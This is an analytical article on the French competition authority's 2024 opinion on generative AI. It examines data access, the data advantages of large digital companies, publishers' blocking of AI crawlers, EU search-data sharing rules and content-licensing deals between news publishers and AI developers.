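# Data access and content licensing in the French competition authority's 2024 opinion on generative AI

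## What did the Autorité examine, and why does data matter to competition in AI?

In *Opinion 24-A-05 of 28 June 2024*, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined competition in generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video. It found that developers need very large amounts of data, that most of this data comes from the open web, and that access to it is becoming less certain. It also found that the largest digital companies have data of their own that rivals cannot easily match. The Autorité warned that exclusive or very costly deals with content owners could break competition law, as could, in principle, using publishers' content without their consent. The opinion is advisory and does not rule on whether any of the practices it describes is lawful.

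### An opinion and how the Autorité made it

According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Missions* page, the Autorité acts for the French state but takes no orders from the government. Its cases are reviewed by a board of 17 members, some from the senior courts and some chosen for their knowledge of economics. When it issues a decision, it rules on what a particular company did. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to the Autorité's *Litigation activity* page. It can also order the company to change its conduct, or close the case by accepting commitments, which are promises by the company that the Autorité makes binding. When it issues an opinion, it analyses a sector or a draft law and recommends changes, which are not binding.

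Opinions can still have effects, sometimes years later. In 2012 the Autorité recommended gradually ending carmakers' monopoly on visible spare parts such as bonnets and mirrors, and France partly adopted the idea in a 2021 law, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Advisory powers* page. Companies can also use an opinion to judge which of their practices might create legal problems. Since 2009 the Autorité has been able to open inquiries of this kind without a request. France counted 153 opinions of all kinds between 2015 and 2024 in its contribution to the OECD's *Market Studies and other Market Analysis Tools for Competition Authorities* (2025).

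The Autorité opened the AI inquiry on its own initiative, announced it on 8 February 2024 and took contributions until 22 March. About 40 companies and other parties replied, along with 10 associations. The Autorité interviewed businesses, government departments and foreign competition authorities. At a hearing on 29 May, it heard Google, Microsoft, the French model developer Mistral AI, the telecoms company Orange, the start-up association France Digitale and a French government directorate. None of these participants was a press publisher, though several publishers raised complaints with the Autorité during the inquiry.

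The Autorité published its opinion less than five months after announcing the work, and much of the evidence is testimony. It often quotes "one stakeholder" without a name, so a reader cannot tell whether a remark about data comes from a start-up that lacks it or a large company that owns it. The Autorité concentrated on the "upstream" part of the industry, where companies design, train and adapt models, and dealt only briefly with the services that reach consumers.

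### Dominance and abuse

Most of the warnings about data concern abuse of a dominant position. A company is dominant when its economic strength lets it act largely independently of its competitors and customers. In its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which draw on EU case law, the European Commission treats a market share of 50% or more, held over a sustained period, as evidence of dominance in all but exceptional cases. It considers dominance generally unlikely below 40%. Dominance is lawful, but the law forbids a dominant company from using its position in certain ways.

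An exclusionary abuse shuts out or weakens competitors by means other than offering something better. In 2017 the Autorité fined the drug maker Janssen-Cilag and its parent company €25 million over a smear campaign among doctors and pharmacists that held back a generic version of a painkiller. An exploitative abuse harms the people a dominant company deals with, through excessive prices or unfair terms. One practice can do both kinds of harm. The European Commission notes that a buyer can be dominant as well as a seller, which matters to publishers because they are suppliers to the AI industry. A dominant AI company might exploit publishers by taking their articles on unfair terms, or exclude rivals by securing exclusive access to those articles.

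An authority must normally define the market in which a company competes before it can find that company dominant. The Autorité declined to define markets for generative AI. It said that an opinion is meant to explain a sector and outline risks, rather than to classify anyone's behaviour under the law. It also thought it was too early, because foundation models (large models trained on broad data, which developers can adapt to many uses) differed widely and companies were still working out how to sell them. The contributors disagreed about the market boundaries. Some saw one market for building general models and a second for specialised ones. Others asked whether a product with generative AI built in still belonged to the same market as one without it. The Autorité suggested that it might sometimes make more sense to analyse whole "ecosystems" of linked products. It came closest to a finding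 of dominance when it remarked that the chip maker Nvidia "appears to have a dominant position" in the components needed for training, but this remark did not concern data.

That caution was reasonable in June 2024, but it limits the Autorité's warnings about abuse over data. The Autorité describes conduct that would be unlawful if a dominant company engaged in it, but leaves open whether any company is dominant. French law also prohibits anticompetitive agreements and abuse of economic dependence, neither of which requires dominance. Abuse of economic dependence means taking advantage of a customer or supplier that has no real alternative, though the Autorité acknowledges that it has rarely found such dependence.

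### What data does at each stage

The Autorité divided a model's life into stages and argued that the value of data changes from one to the next. For example, suppose a French daily reports this morning, in 700 words, that a court has blocked the closure of a local factory.

The developer first trains the model by running enormous quantities of text through it, comparing its predictions with the real text, and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to make the predictions more accurate. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI estimated that language models improve as the volume of training data grows, and developers then competed on size. Meta reported training its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word), seven times as many as it used for the version released less than a year earlier.

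Most training text comes from sources that anyone can access. The best known is Common Crawl, an American non-profit founded in 2007 that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. Its May 2024 crawl contained almost 3 billion pages, or just under 400 terabytes. Developers then have to clean and score the text to remove poor material, which one contributor told the Autorité can take several months. Another said developers rarely disclose what they keep, because the selection is a major competitive advantage.

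According to the Autorité's analysis, text matters at this stage for its volume and descriptive value, meaning how much it conveys about facts and reasoning. The factory article offers little of either. At roughly a thousand tokens, it would make up one part in fifteen billion of the text used to train Llama 3, and an encyclopaedia entry on employment law would probably be more useful.

Fine-tuning adapts the trained model to a task or a field. The original developer or anyone else with the model's weights can do it, using far less data and less computing power than the initial training required. Some of the data consists of people's ratings of the model's answers, which the developer uses to adjust the model towards the answers they prefer. Much of the rest is proprietary, such as a company's internal documents or a hospital's records. Data is more valuable at this stage when it is specific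 to the task or field. For example, a firm building an assistant for employment lawyers would want thousands of court judgments but could do without a journalist's summary of one, while a firm building a tool to draft news reports would want a newspaper's whole archive, including the latest articles.

Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers. In its simplest form, it needs no data except the user's question. But a model has no record of events after its training data, so it may lack the information to answer a question about current events, such as whether a factory is going to close. Grounding addresses this problem by searching for outside material and adding it to the user's question, so that the model can draw on both in its answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is one method of grounding. Google described a step of this kind for its Gemini chatbot, which sends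 a query to Google Search to collect information for the reply.

A news article is very valuable when a chatbot needs it to answer a question about a recent court ruling. Without that article or another report of the ruling, the chatbot can't answer or gives an outdated answer. The Autorité identified relevance and timeliness as the sources of value at inference. Timeliness fades, so a report of the ruling will be worth much less once an appeal court has ruled. The Autorité therefore concluded that press content is essential to companies running grounded chatbots but only marginally important in training. It recommended that licences specify which uses they cover and reflect what the data is worth for each.

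The distinction is useful, but the Autorité presented it as reasoning about "the current state of technology" and measured nothing. Any single page is negligible among billions, but the Autorité offered no evidence on whether a model trained without any newspapers would be noticeably worse, which is what matters for competition. "Essential" also fits the press as a whole better than any one title, since a chatbot may need only one of the ten newspapers that report a ruling. News matters most when models answer the public's questions, and this belongs to the downstream part of the industry, which the Autorité examined only in passing.

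### Why public data is getting harder to use

Developers often call web data "public", meaning that anyone can open the page, but copyright still covers much of it. French law lets people copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the author has not objected, for example through a machine-readable notice. The amount of web data a developer can safely use therefore depends partly on how many copyright owners opt out.

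The Autorité saw signs of growing resistance to AI developers' use of online content. The *New York Times* had sued Microsoft and OpenAI over copyright, and ADAGP, a French visual artists' society, had issued a guide to opting out. In 2023 Reddit and Twitter raised the price of the interfaces through which developers collect posts in bulk. One contributor said that nobody could now scrape the entire internet as OpenAI had done for GPT-3. If good public data ran short, developers would have to rely more on proprietary data, which would favour companies that already own it or can afford to license it.

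On some of the Autorité's own evidence, however, the raw volume of data was not obviously scarce in mid-2024. In May 2024 the AI company Hugging Face published FineWeb, a free dataset of 15 trillion tokens drawn from Common Crawl, about the amount Meta reported for Llama 3. Developers could also generate artificial text with an existing model. Researchers at Stanford did so for less than $600 to build a specialised version of an earlier Llama model, although synthetic data can pass on errors and bias. The stronger concerns were legal risk and whether good, recent material would remain openly available.

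Later evidence supports those worries, especially for news. Site owners usually refuse crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, through a file called robots.txt, which well-behaved crawlers obey. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reconstructs the history of these files from Common Crawl's releases. The share of pages refusing OpenAI's GPTBot rose after the company announced it in summer 2023. Refusals of Anthropic's and Perplexity's crawlers also grew, while the share refusing Googlebot, which indexes pages for Google Search, stayed flat. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that roughly 75% of the news publishers sampled had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, while fewer than 10% of the top retailers blocked AI crawlers.

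Some publishers have since moved from refusing AI crawlers one by one to blocking them by default. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reported in June that Reuters and *Time* now admit only the bots they have approved. By November, the *Wall Street Journal* had also begun to block bots by default, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026).

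The web as a whole remains much more open to AI training crawlers than news sites are. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers 10,000 leading websites on 25 November 2026. Of the 6,368 whose robots.txt file AnswerIndex could retrieve, 17.8% refused Common Crawl's crawler and 16.8% refused GPTBot, the main training crawlers. AnswerIndex first published figures above 25% because it had counted sites that withheld the file as blocking every crawler, and it corrected them four days later.

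The web content still open to AI crawlers is not representative of what was open before. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers in robots.txt more than misinformation sites do. A developer who respects every restriction may therefore lose high-quality data faster than it loses data overall.

Site owners also distinguish between uses of their content. Only 6.7% of the sites that AnswerIndex could read refused OpenAI's search crawler, well under half the rate for GPTBot, even though the Autorité considered news most valuable in grounded answers. Owners probably accept the search crawler because it can bring readers back to their sites. The same motive would explain why few refuse Googlebot. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found that 4.0% of the sites it examined refused Googlebot, while 9.5% refused the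 crawler for Common Crawl, whose free archive is open to any newcomer.

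## Do the largest digital companies have a data advantage that rivals cannot copy?

The Autorité de la concurrence concluded in 2024 that the largest digital companies have a data advantage that rivals cannot copy. It showed that Google, Meta and Microsoft hold data that other developers cannot get on the same terms, but it did not measure how much this data improves their models. By May 2026, two of the three most used AI assistants came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had started without a large search engine or social network. The advantage seems most likely to last in search, where the EU ordered Google in July 2026 to share some of its data with rivals, including providers of AI chatbots.

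### What the companies hold

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has the widest range of data. Its search index is a constantly updated record of web pages. Alphabet also collects data through the Chrome browser, Google Maps and its advertising business, and it owns Google Books and YouTube, which reportedly hosts 10 billion videos. A developer can train a model on the videos or their transcripts. Microsoft has the index behind its Bing search engine and owns GitHub, the leading site for sharing computer code.

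In February 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Facebook and Instagram had hundreds of billions of publicly shared images and tens of billions of public videos. Meta estimated that this was more than the Common Crawl dataset. Zuckerberg had reason to make the company's assets sound large to investors, but Meta probably does have far more images than open datasets do. LAION-5B, an open collection that the Autorité listed, has almost 6 billion images with descriptions, less than a thirtieth of the number Zuckerberg gave.

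Anyone can look at much of this material, but the companies' terms of use restrict copying. After rumours that OpenAI had trained its video generator, Sora, on YouTube videos, YouTube's chief executive said this would be "a clear violation" of the site's terms. Microsoft reportedly threatened in 2023 to stop licensing Bing's data to rival search engines if they used it for their own generative AI tools.

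However, owning a platform does not by itself give a company the right to use all the content on it. One contributor pointed out that the data these companies handle includes other people's copyrighted work and personal information. The Autorité accepted this point but did not estimate how much of the data the companies could lawfully use for training.

Smaller companies sometimes have better data for a particular field. A drug company's clinical trial results, for example, could help it adapt a model for medical use. But the largest digital companies have moved into specialised fields too. Google has health data from its Fitbit devices, and Amazon has acquired One Medical, a healthcare provider.

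### How users' feedback improves a model

The Autorité argued that a company with many users can improve its model faster, and that this could quickly strengthen an already strong position. Suppose two chatbots, one with a hundred million users and the other with ten thousand, answer questions about the factory whose closure a court has blocked. Thousands of people ask the larger chatbot about the factory, and some of them mark its answer as wrong or rephrase the question. From this feedback, the developer finds that the chatbot relied on an article from before the ruling, and changes how it selects sources. It can also use people's ratings to fine-tune its next model. The answers get better, more people choose the chatbot, and the developer receives more feedback. The smaller developer may get so few complaints that it never notices the problem.

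Each step is plausible, but the evidence for the whole loop was testimony from contributors, several of whom described a "virtuous circle". Nobody measured how much the extra feedback improved a model. A developer probably learns very little from the thousandth complaint about the same mistake, and a small developer can pay people to rate answers. The Autorité wrote only that these effects "could constitute a barrier to entry in the future".

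The Autorité de la concurrence returned to the subject in its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion on AI agents, which are assistants such as ChatGPT that can increasingly carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It found that agents do not seem to benefit from direct network effects, where each new user makes a service more useful to the others, as on a social network. But it thought a larger user base helps a developer indirectly, by improving recommendations and attracting other businesses to build on the service. Many people use several agents, so more than one developer can learn from them.

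### Could rivals manage with public data?

Most of the large companies told the Autorité that their advantage was smaller than it looked, because anyone can collect data from the web or download open datasets. There is a good case for this view, since a rival does not need the same data as Google if its model can learn the same things from other sources. A model that has already learned from thousands of pages about employment law gains little from one more. The open dataset FineWeb alone gave every developer free access to about as much text as Meta had used for Llama 3. Meta also had all the posts on its own platforms, yet when it announced Llama 3 it reported that all the training text came from publicly available sources.

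Hugging Face, the company that published FineWeb, hosted more than 158,000 other datasets. Developers could fill some of the remaining gaps with synthetic data, which is often cheaper to obtain and reduces the difficulties of using personal information.

These substitutes work better for text than for video. YouTube Commons, an open dataset from April 2024, has transcripts of just over two million videos, or roughly one in every 5,000 on the site. Besides the risk of copying a model's errors and biases, synthetic data requires a good model to generate it. The Stanford researchers, for example, used ChatGPT. Some model providers, including OpenAI, now forbid customers to use a model's output to develop a competing model, as the Autorité noted in 2026.

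The Autorité answered the companies with several arguments of varying strength. One was that their models had learned from both proprietary and public data, so the companies had all the data their rivals had and more. The Autorité gave no source for this claim, and Meta's account of Llama 3 is inconsistent with it.

The authority also said that public data was becoming harder to use, and later evidence supports this. More sites refuse Common Crawl's crawler than refuse Googlebot, so Google can still collect pages for its search index that a newcomer relying on Common Crawl would miss.

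The Autorité saw licensing deals between developers and content owners as a further sign that public data might not be enough. This is weaker evidence, because a developer might sign a deal to avoid a lawsuit or to get today's news for its chatbot. The Autorité's last argument was that even if everyone had the same data, the large companies would still have more computing power and more experience preparing it. That is probably true, but it makes data look less important, since it implies that equal access would not be enough for rivals to catch up.

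### Opening public archives

The Autorité wanted to reduce the gap by increasing the supply of open data. In Proposal 9, it called for public and private organisations to make data available for training and fine-tuning, and for more initiatives to distribute text, images and video in French. It suggested that the Institut national de l'audiovisuel (INA), which keeps France's radio and television archives, and the Bibliothèque nationale de France (BnF), the national library, could open their very large collections to developers. Companies could contribute specialised data from their industries.

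The archives could help most where open data is scarcest. FineWeb contains only English text, while INA has decades of French speech and video. But Google and Meta could use an open archive too, so the proposal would help small developers reach an adequate standard without removing the large companies' lead. The Autorité also left the conditions of access "to be defined", which is the difficult part because other people own the copyright in much of what a library or broadcasting archive holds.

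In February 2026, according to the Autorité, the French government's digital directorate described a trial service that lets any AI agent search the datasets on the public portal data.gouv.fr. The service helps agents find official information when they answer questions, but it is a much smaller step than opening the television archives for training.

### What the market looked like in 2026

If proprietary data were decisive, the companies with the most of it should have the largest market shares. Citing figures from the research firm Sensor Tower, the Autorité reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the worldwide AI agent sector in May 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026), ChatGPT had 46.4%, Google's Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%. These percentages match the monthly user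 numbers in the same article, so they measure share of users rather than revenue.

Of the three companies, only Google already had a large consumer business when generative AI took off. The Autorité acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic had won important positions without controlling the whole chain of production. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the best reasoning models of the time. Amazon used Anthropic's Claude alongside its own models in its shopping assistant, and Apple turned to models from OpenAI and Google. Both had plenty of customers and money but evidently still lacked a model of their own that was good enough for every purpose.

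This counts against the idea that rivals need a search engine or social network to build a leading model. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary start-up can build one, because OpenAI had Microsoft as a partner and Anthropic had Amazon and Google. OpenAI also reported more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026, so if the feedback loop is strong, it now benefits OpenAI too. Gemini has gained users quickly, but its place on Android phones could explain that at least as well as Google's data.

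Based on responses to its consultation, the Autorité reported that the barriers it had identified in 2024, including access to data, remained. It thought the data barrier was particularly high for general-purpose agents and agents that deal with news. In professional uses, a customer's internal documents might replace the data that a small developer lacks. For instance, a law firm can give an agent access to its own case files.

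*AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence's English summary, states that vertically integrated companies have usage data that competitors "cannot reasonably replicate". The full opinion is more cautious and fits the evidence better. It states that data advantages can raise barriers when competitors cannot reasonably replicate them, but leaves open how often that happens.

The strongest example of data that is difficult to replicate comes from search. One contributor attributed the quality of Google's tools to its ability to crawl the web, keep its information current and rank sources by quality. A chatbot needs these abilities to answer questions about recent events, such as a court ruling issued that morning.

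### When withholding data could be an abuse

The Autorité was concerned that companies with valuable data might use it to hold back competitors. It relied heavily on an April 2024 study by the start-up association France Digitale, based on interviews with about 40 companies. France Digitale warned that a company with a web index could refuse to let rival developers use it, or offer better access to its own AI service and its partners. Such a company could also discourage others from supplying data to rivals, for example by offering a website advertising or cloud services on condition that the site blocks rival developers' crawlers.

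These claims were mostly predictions, and France Digitale's members would benefit from easier access. Microsoft's reported threat over Bing was the closest the Autorité came to an actual example. The Autorité said it would look closely at partnerships that give a large company a lot of data. It was more worried about a partnership with a data broker, which could supply information from many sources, than about a manufacturer that fine-tunes a large company's model on its own records.

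Proving an abuse would be difficult. Even a dominant company does not normally have to help its competitors. In its 1998 *Bronner* judgment, which concerned a newspaper's home-delivery network, the EU's Court of Justice required the competitor to show, among other things, that it could not do business without access and had no real or potential substitute. Datasets such as FineWeb make that hard to show for ordinary training text. A rival would have a better argument about an up-to-date web index, although it would have to explain why it could not use Bing's instead of Google's.

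The Autorité noted that in June 2026 the European Commission imposed interim measures on Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for competing AI assistants. The dispute is mainly about reaching users, but an assistant that reaches more users also collects more feedback.

Companies can also refuse access by citing privacy or security. The French government's AI Commission gave the example of a tutoring model, which would probably need to learn from conversations between teachers and students. An education platform might refuse to share such conversations with a start-up because they contain personal data, while using them to train its own tutor. Privacy law might require the refusal, or the platform might be using the law as an excuse. Several contributors told the Autorité that major companies were misusing privacy and security rules in this way, but the opinion gives no names or details.

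The Autorité cited the EU court's 2023 judgment in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (case C-252/21). Germany's competition authority had ordered Meta to stop combining Facebook users' data with data from other services and websites without the users' consent. The court confirmed that a competition authority investigating an abuse of dominance can find a breach of EU privacy law if it cooperates with the privacy regulators. Meta was accused of using too much personal data, whereas the French concern is about companies refusing to share it, but the judgment is still useful because it lets a competition authority examine what privacy law requires instead of accepting the company's interpretation.

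### Sharing Google's search data

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places special duties on a few very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, without requiring proof of an abuse. Under Article 6(11), a gatekeeper in search must share anonymised data with rival search engines on fair terms. The data covers what people search for, how the results rank, and which results people view and click. Google is the only gatekeeper in search, according to *Rolling with the Punches* (2026), so Microsoft has no such duty for Bing.

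Google's first attempt to comply is the clearest case so far of a privacy measure that left rivals with little usable data. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page reports that Google removed between 90% and 100% of unique search queries and excluded AI chatbots from the scheme. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* explains that Google's method deleted almost every rare search. Rare searches are valuable because a small search engine seldom sees them, but they are also more likely to identify the person who typed them. Google therefore had a real privacy problem to solve, and the episode does not prove that it used privacy as a pretext.

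On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted binding measures that make chatbots with search functions eligible to receive Google's search data. Google must remove usernames and other identifiers, delete queries with sensitive terms, and place each person in a group of at least 1,000 users with the same location, device type and language. Recipients must accept contractual limits and yearly audits. Google can normally charge only the extra cost of sharing the data plus a reasonable return.

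A chatbot developer could use the data to learn which sources people prefer for questions about court rulings, but the data must be at least seven days old. The European Commission also forbids recipients to train general-purpose models on the data, and each can receive it for no more than five years. Recipients need at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, which excludes the smallest start-ups. They must also have offered search there for two years or, if they are newer, have raised more than €50 million. Google has until January 2027 to finalise its prices, so it is too early to judge whether the measures help competitors.

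The EU measures do not give rivals a copy of Google's index, which was France Digitale's main example. Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 ruling in *United States v. Google* went somewhat further. It ordered Google to give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some index data, mainly web addresses and basic information about each page, as well as some data about users' searches. Google appealed in January 2026. Neither the EU measures nor the US ruling requires Google to share YouTube's videos, and neither applies to Meta's collection of images.

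## When could a content-licensing deal shut out rival AI developers?

A licensing deal could shut out rivals if a large AI developer bought content they needed, on terms that stopped them from buying it too. The Autorité de la concurrence warned in 2024 that high payments, exclusive contracts and offers of cloud services in return for content could have this effect. It gave no example of a developer losing access to content this way, and by the end of 2025 *Le Monde* had deals with three AI companies. Exclusive contracts are the most serious risk, because without them a publisher can sell the same articles to every developer.

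### The deals behind the warning

The Autorité took its figures for licensing prices mainly from press reports. Google had agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year for its users' posts. OpenAI had reportedly offered several media groups between $1 million and $5 million a year. Its agreement with News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, was worth almost $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, at least ten times the earlier offers. But News Corp owns many titles, so the price per newspaper rose by less.

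The Autorité also listed ten agreements that OpenAI had announced by 20 June 2024. OpenAI signed with the Associated Press in July 2023 and the German group Axel Springer that December. *Le Monde* and Spain's Prisa Media followed in March 2024, and the *Financial Times* in April. In May OpenAI added Dotdash Meredith, Reddit, News Corp, Vox Media and *The Atlantic*. In this list, the Autorité misspelled Dotdash Meredith, wrote "Prisma Media" for Prisa Media, and gave News Corp's country as the United Kingdom instead of the United States.

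The Autorité said that model developers could not offer content owners as much money as the major digital companies could. But it also reported that OpenAI, which it classed as a model developer, was the only company to have signed content-licensing deals with press publishers by mid-2024. That does not fit this argument well, although OpenAI was a start-up with Microsoft's backing.

### When a high price becomes a barrier

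The Autorité's concern about high payments comes from the economics of "raising rivals' costs". The Autorité cited a 1983 article of that name, in which the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued that a company can gain from a practice that raises its own costs if it raises its competitors' costs by more. The competitors then have to charge more or offer a worse product, and the company can win their customers or raise its own prices.

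A licence can shut out smaller developers because its cost does not have to depend on how many people use the chatbot. If two hypothetical developers each paid $50 million a year, roughly what OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp, the licence would cost $0.10 per user for the one with 500 million users and $10 per user for the one with 5 million. The smaller developer could hardly recover that if most of its users were on a free version.

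But the publisher has good reason to offer the smaller developer a lower price. Digital content is a non-rival good, so the publisher can sell it to one developer without having less to sell to another. At $0.10 per user, the smaller developer would pay $500,000 a year, almost all of it extra profit for the publisher. The larger developer's payment harms the smaller one only if something prevents this second sale.

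A publisher may have several reasons not to offer a smaller developer a lower price. It may fear that its largest customer will demand the same discount when its contract is renewed, or it may have promised that customer the lowest price. If it is suing other developers, it may not want a judge to treat a cheap licence as evidence of what its articles are worth. It may also decide that $500,000 does not justify months of negotiation. The Autorité did not settle whether publishers would charge different model developers different prices, but noted that it knew of no press publisher that had done so.

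A high price alone does not prove an abuse. A developer with 500 million users gets more out of an article than one with 5 million, so it can sensibly pay more. A developer may also be paying to end a legal dispute. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in June that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* had settled its lawsuit against OpenAI through a commercial deal. Publishers also benefit when developers bid against each other for good journalism.

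Some contributors told the Autorité that a powerful company could recover a very high payment for content once weaker competitors had left the market. To act on that theory, the Autorité would have to show that the company was dominant and that the payment was likely to exclude competitors. Evidence might include a price far above what the content could earn the buyer, or internal documents about which rivals could not match it.

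### Buying exclusivity

Under an exclusive deal, the publisher cannot also sell to the smaller developer, so in the example it gives up $500,000 a year. The larger developer can therefore become the only buyer by raising its $50 million offer by just over $500,000, or about 1%.

The larger developer would want to do so if the customers it gained or kept were worth more than that. Suppose each user brings it $20 a year in profit, which is also an invented figure. It would cover the cost by attracting 25,000 of the smaller developer's users, or one in every 200. If the publisher's articles are what makes a chatbot good at answering questions about French news, the deal could be worth much more than it costs.

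An exclusive deal is a much less attractive way to shut out a smaller developer if that developer can get the same facts elsewhere. If ten newspapers report that a court has blocked a factory closure, an exclusive deal with one of them achieves little. The larger developer would have to sign the others too, and the last few could hold out for a very high price, since any one of them could defeat the plan by selling to the smaller developer.

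The cost of exclusivity also depends on who else wants the content. Twenty small developers might together offer the publisher $10 million. A second developer with 500 million users might offer $50 million by itself, so shutting it out would double the price of the licence. Exclusivity is cheapest when all the remaining competitors are small. With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all competing for users in 2026, exclusive rights to general news would probably be expensive. Specialised content looks more vulnerable to exclusive deals. A publisher of commentary on employment law may have no close substitute, and the start-ups that need its archive may have little money to bid for it.

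Exclusivity can also have legitimate reasons. A developer that pays to digitise a regional newspaper's paper archive may want sole use for a year or two to recover the expense. But the Autorité would find it easier to start a case against an exclusive licence than against a high price, because it could treat the licence as an anticompetitive agreement. It would not need to prove dominance, though it would still need to show harm to competition.

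### Paying with technology

Developers can also offer publishers cloud computing or access to their AI models instead of money. Some contributors told the Autorité that such arrangements would favour whichever developer reached a publisher first. A newspaper that has built its archive search and translation tools on one company's models may see less reason to negotiate with another. The Autorité's list of deals already included one of roughly this kind, the 2023 agreement between the Associated Press and OpenAI, which the Associated Press had announced as an exchange of news content and technology.

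A company that owns data centres has a further advantage when it pays a publisher in cloud services. Services with a list price of $1 million cost it less than that to provide, whereas a developer without a cloud business has to find the full amount in cash. This form of payment does not itself prevent a publisher from accepting computing from one developer and money from another. The risk to competitors is greater if the contract is also exclusive, or if changing cloud suppliers would be costly for the publisher.

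### Proposal 8

In Proposal 8, the Autorité suggested that public authorities encourage rights holders to price content according to its use and offer it in bundles. For example, a newspaper might charge little for training a model on its articles and much more for supplying a chatbot with daily news.

Licensing content in bundles is meant to reduce transaction costs, the time and money spent finding the owner, negotiating and drawing up a contract. These costs matter most in training. Suppose a developer valued all the text that Meta used for Llama 3 at $1 billion. A 700-word article would be worth about seven cents, too little to justify negotiating a contract. The Autorité mentioned two remedies that others had proposed, without choosing between them. With a collective licence, one organisation grants permission on behalf of many rights holders. A "safe harbour" would protect certain developers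 from legal liability if they met standards of transparency and ethics. Those developers would not have to negotiate at all, but publishers would lose much of their bargaining power.

Setting prices according to how the articles are used would not solve the problem in the worked example. Both developers want the articles for the same purpose, to answer users' questions, so both could still be charged $50 million. The smaller one needs a price that varies with its size, such as a fee per user or a share of revenue.

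The Autorité also did not explain who should set the prices. If each publisher sets its own, a developer still has to deal with hundreds of price lists. If publishers agree on prices, they may be forming a cartel. A bundle containing every national newspaper would have no real substitute, so its seller could charge high prices, which small developers would be least able to afford.

This question is becoming more pressing as publishers organise. About 40 media companies, including Agence France-Presse (AFP), Radio France and the *New York Times*, joined an international coalition called SPUR in October 2026, according to Puremédias' *L'AFP, Radio France, le New York Times rejoignent une coalition de médias* (2026). They want more influence over AI companies and fair payment for their content. Competition law gives them wide freedom to agree on technical standards or argue for new legislation,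 but much less to agree on prices.

### Who has signed since 2024

The Autorité's remark that no press publisher had sold to several developers at different prices is now at least partly out of date. *Le Monde*, which already had a deal with OpenAI, announced another with the AI search company Perplexity in May 2025. That December, Meta named it among the publishers supplying news to its AI assistant. *Le Monde* has not published what each company pays, so it is unclear whether the prices differ. But none of these contracts can have given one developer exclusive use of *Le Monde*'s journalism.

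Even in 2024, the remark was true only because the Autorité limited it to the press, since Reddit had sold its posts to both Google and OpenAI. In a stock market filing that the Autorité quoted, Reddit valued its January 2024 data licences at $203 million in total over two to three years. Google's $60 million a year would come to at most $180 million, which suggests that Reddit had another paying customer before OpenAI signed.

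Smaller developers can get licences too. In January 2025 the French company Mistral AI signed an agreement with AFP, whose terms Farchy and Blain (2025) quote in *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*. AFP's articles work as a "module" that Mistral connects to its system and can disconnect when the contract ends, and Mistral may not train its models on them. The deal shows that OpenAI was no longer the only developer signing such agreements. However, AFP is an unusually willing seller, since a news agency earns its money by selling the same reports to many customers. Mistral is also not a typical small developer, since it raised €385 million in a single funding round in December 2023.

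OpenAI has signed with more than one French publisher, although Farchy and Blain expected it to stop at one well-known publisher in each European country, because other newspapers would offer much the same news. In November 2026 the media titles owned by the luxury group LVMH, among them *Le Parisien*, *Les Echos* and *Paris Match*, signed with OpenAI, according to Blick's *Les médias de LVMH signent un accord avec OpenAI* (2026). Two days later OpenAI announced an agreement with Groupe Figaro for current articles and archives, which ChatGPT will present as summaries and excerpts with links. These agreements came more than two and a half years after *Le Monde*'s, which gives some support to the concern about first movers.

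Google has signed far more publications. Its "News AI" licensing programme pays more than 400 worldwide, including Axios and CNN, according to *Google paie 400 titres de presse et augmente les liens* (Lecaussin, 2026). That commentary praises Google for paying without being legally required to. A start-up might manage one contract with AFP but would struggle to negotiate 400. By 2026, the number of contracts may have become as large an obstacle for small developers as the price of each one.

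### What the CSPLA's experts proposed

The Autorité addressed Proposal 8 partly to the Conseil supérieur de la propriété littéraire et artistique (CSPLA), which advises France's culture ministry on copyright. The minister had asked the council in April 2024 to study payment for cultural content used in AI. In June 2025 the council received two reports, one on the law and one on the economics, and their authors alone took responsibility for them.

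Farchy and Blain, who wrote the economics report, agreed that the value of data changes from one stage to the next, but rejected pricing it by stage. A developer could buy articles cheaply for training and then use them for fine-tuning, and the publisher would have trouble finding out. They preferred to base the price on the purpose of the finished AI system, which outsiders can see. Developers would pay a basic rate for general models, more for specialised cultural and media systems, and the most for systems whose output competes with the original works.

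Pricing by how specialised the model is would be easier to check than pricing by stage, but it would underprice chatbots. ChatGPT runs on a general model, so it would fall in the cheapest category. Yet when it summarises that morning's court ruling, some users will have no reason to read the newspaper, so it competes with the press as directly as a specialised news tool does.

Another of Farchy and Blain's ideas would help small developers more. They wanted to base payments on companies' revenue from selling AI services rather than on developing models. If the fee were a percentage of that revenue, a small developer could pay a small amount to use the same articles as a large one.

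Farchy and Blain also proposed a marketplace that would bring together the files, the legal permission to use them and the price. Publishers would join voluntarily, set their own prices and remain free to sell elsewhere or refuse. Developers would save on transaction costs. The marketplace would also avoid the main competition problem with bundles, because publishers would not have to agree on a common price. But the most sought-after publishers have the least need to join, and Farchy and Blain left open who would pay to run the marketplace.

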